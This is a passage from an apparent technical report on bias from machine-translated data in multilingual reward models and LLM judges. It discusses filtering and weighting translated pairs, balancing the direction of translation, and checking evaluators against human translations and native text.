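Son and colleagues offer indirect evidence that translated tests can mislead developers about evaluators. Evaluators' results on MM-Eval correlated with how well they picked the best of several responses, while their results on English-only and machine-translated benchmarks did not. But MM-Eval also contains different tasks from those benchmarks, so translation may not be the reason.

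Most evaluators score answers written by language models, which may contain translationese of their own, so native human writing isn't always the right test either. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* found signs of it even in English, though results on a second dataset suggested that this might be noise. If models' Hindi answers resemble translations, training on translations is closer to actual use than it first appears. But a rater of web documents mostly needs to work on text that people wrote.

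### Filtering and weighting pairs

The simplest safeguard is to estimate the quality of each translation and discard the bad ones. Part of M-RewardBench tests whether evaluators can recognise the better of two translations, in both directions between English and German and between English and Chinese. The labels come from human translators' ratings. The easy pairs contrast the highest- and lowest-rated of five translations, and the hard pairs have closer ratings. These are average accuracies in percent over the four directions:

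| Evaluator | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (judge) | 92.8 | 72.3 |
| URM-LLaMA (reward model) | 91.3 | 68.3 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

Evaluators can therefore catch most large differences in quality but miss many smaller ones. German and Chinese are high-resource languages, so filters may work less well in lower-resource ones. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* cites evidence that language models are unreliable at checking translations in low-resource languages unless the prompt includes examples.

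Suppose 500 of 10,000 translations contain serious errors and a filter wrongly discards 10% of the good ones. If the filter catches 80% of the flawed translations, 1.2% of the remaining pairs are bad, compared with 3.4% if it catches only 40%.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* used a more detailed method that automatically marks the words or phrases containing errors, and checked it against expert annotations. This method could suit the dosage example, where one phrase is wrong in an otherwise fluent answer. But filtering out errors leaves translationese in the data.

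A developer can keep all the pairs and multiply each one's consistency loss by a weight w, the estimated probability that the translation is faithful. If the pair with the wrong dose gets a weight of 0.1, its pull falls from 0.905 to 0.09. An accurate pair with a gap of 0.5 and a weight of 0.95 has a pull of 0.23, so it now counts for more than the pair with the wrong dose.

Filtering and weighting both reduce the influence of languages with poor translations, which are often the languages where evaluators need the most help. Rescaling the weights so that every language has the same total influence would fix this imbalance, but it would also restore much of the influence of the bad translations. A developer with very few good pairs in a language is probably better off paying for new ones. There seems to be no published test of either method in consistency training for evaluators.

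### Translating in both directions

Filtering can't remove a bias towards or against translated text in general, but balancing the direction of translation can help. In the earlier example, translating from English to Hindi gives a gap of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Translating from Hindi to English adds the 0.4 to the English score instead, so the gap is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The two gaps average 0.2, which is the reward model's real bias towards Hindi.

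The effects of translation cancel only if they are equally large in both languages. If translation added 0.4 points in Hindi but only 0.1 in English, the average would be 0.35. Balancing also requires prompts and answers originally written in Hindi, which are harder to find than English ones. Chen and colleagues compared two translation directions for MuRating but didn't combine them, so their results don't test this safeguard.

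A result from content moderation shows why the direction of translation matters. Zhou, Resck and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Perspective API, a tool that rates how toxic a comment is. In that study, Nogara and colleagues found that the tool would moderate about four times as many German tweets as English translations of them. The tool may be stricter in German, but translation may also have softened some of the insults. Translating English tweets into German and repeating the test would help separate the two explanations.

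### Human translations and native text as checks

A developer can also hold out a small *anchor set* of human translations from training. A few hundred responses per language might be enough, with a second translator checking each translation. The evaluator scores both a human and a machine translation of every response. If training reduces the score gap with English to 0.1 points on the machine translations but leaves it at 0.5 on the human ones, the evaluator has adapted to the machine translations.

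An anchor set protects mainly against errors and patterns specific to machine translation. Since human translations also contain translationese, a good result on the anchor set doesn't guarantee a good result on native writing.

Testing this requires comparing native and translated text in the same language. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* comes closest, by comparing human texts with their back-translations. But its main source, Belebele, consists mostly of human translations, so in most languages the test compares a machine translation with a human one rather than with native writing.

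For a stronger test, the developer would collect answers originally written in Hindi and Hindi translations of English answers. Hindi speakers would rate both kinds without knowing which was which, and the developer would compare the evaluator's scores for answers with the same human rating. If a reward model gave translated answers rated 4 out of 5 an average score of 1.8, and native answers with the same rating an average of 1.4, it would have a 0.4-point bias towards translations.

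This test needs no English scores and doesn't depend on any translation being as good as its original. Running it before and after consistency training would show whether the evaluator had adapted to translated text. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations four times out of five would take about 400 answers of each kind.
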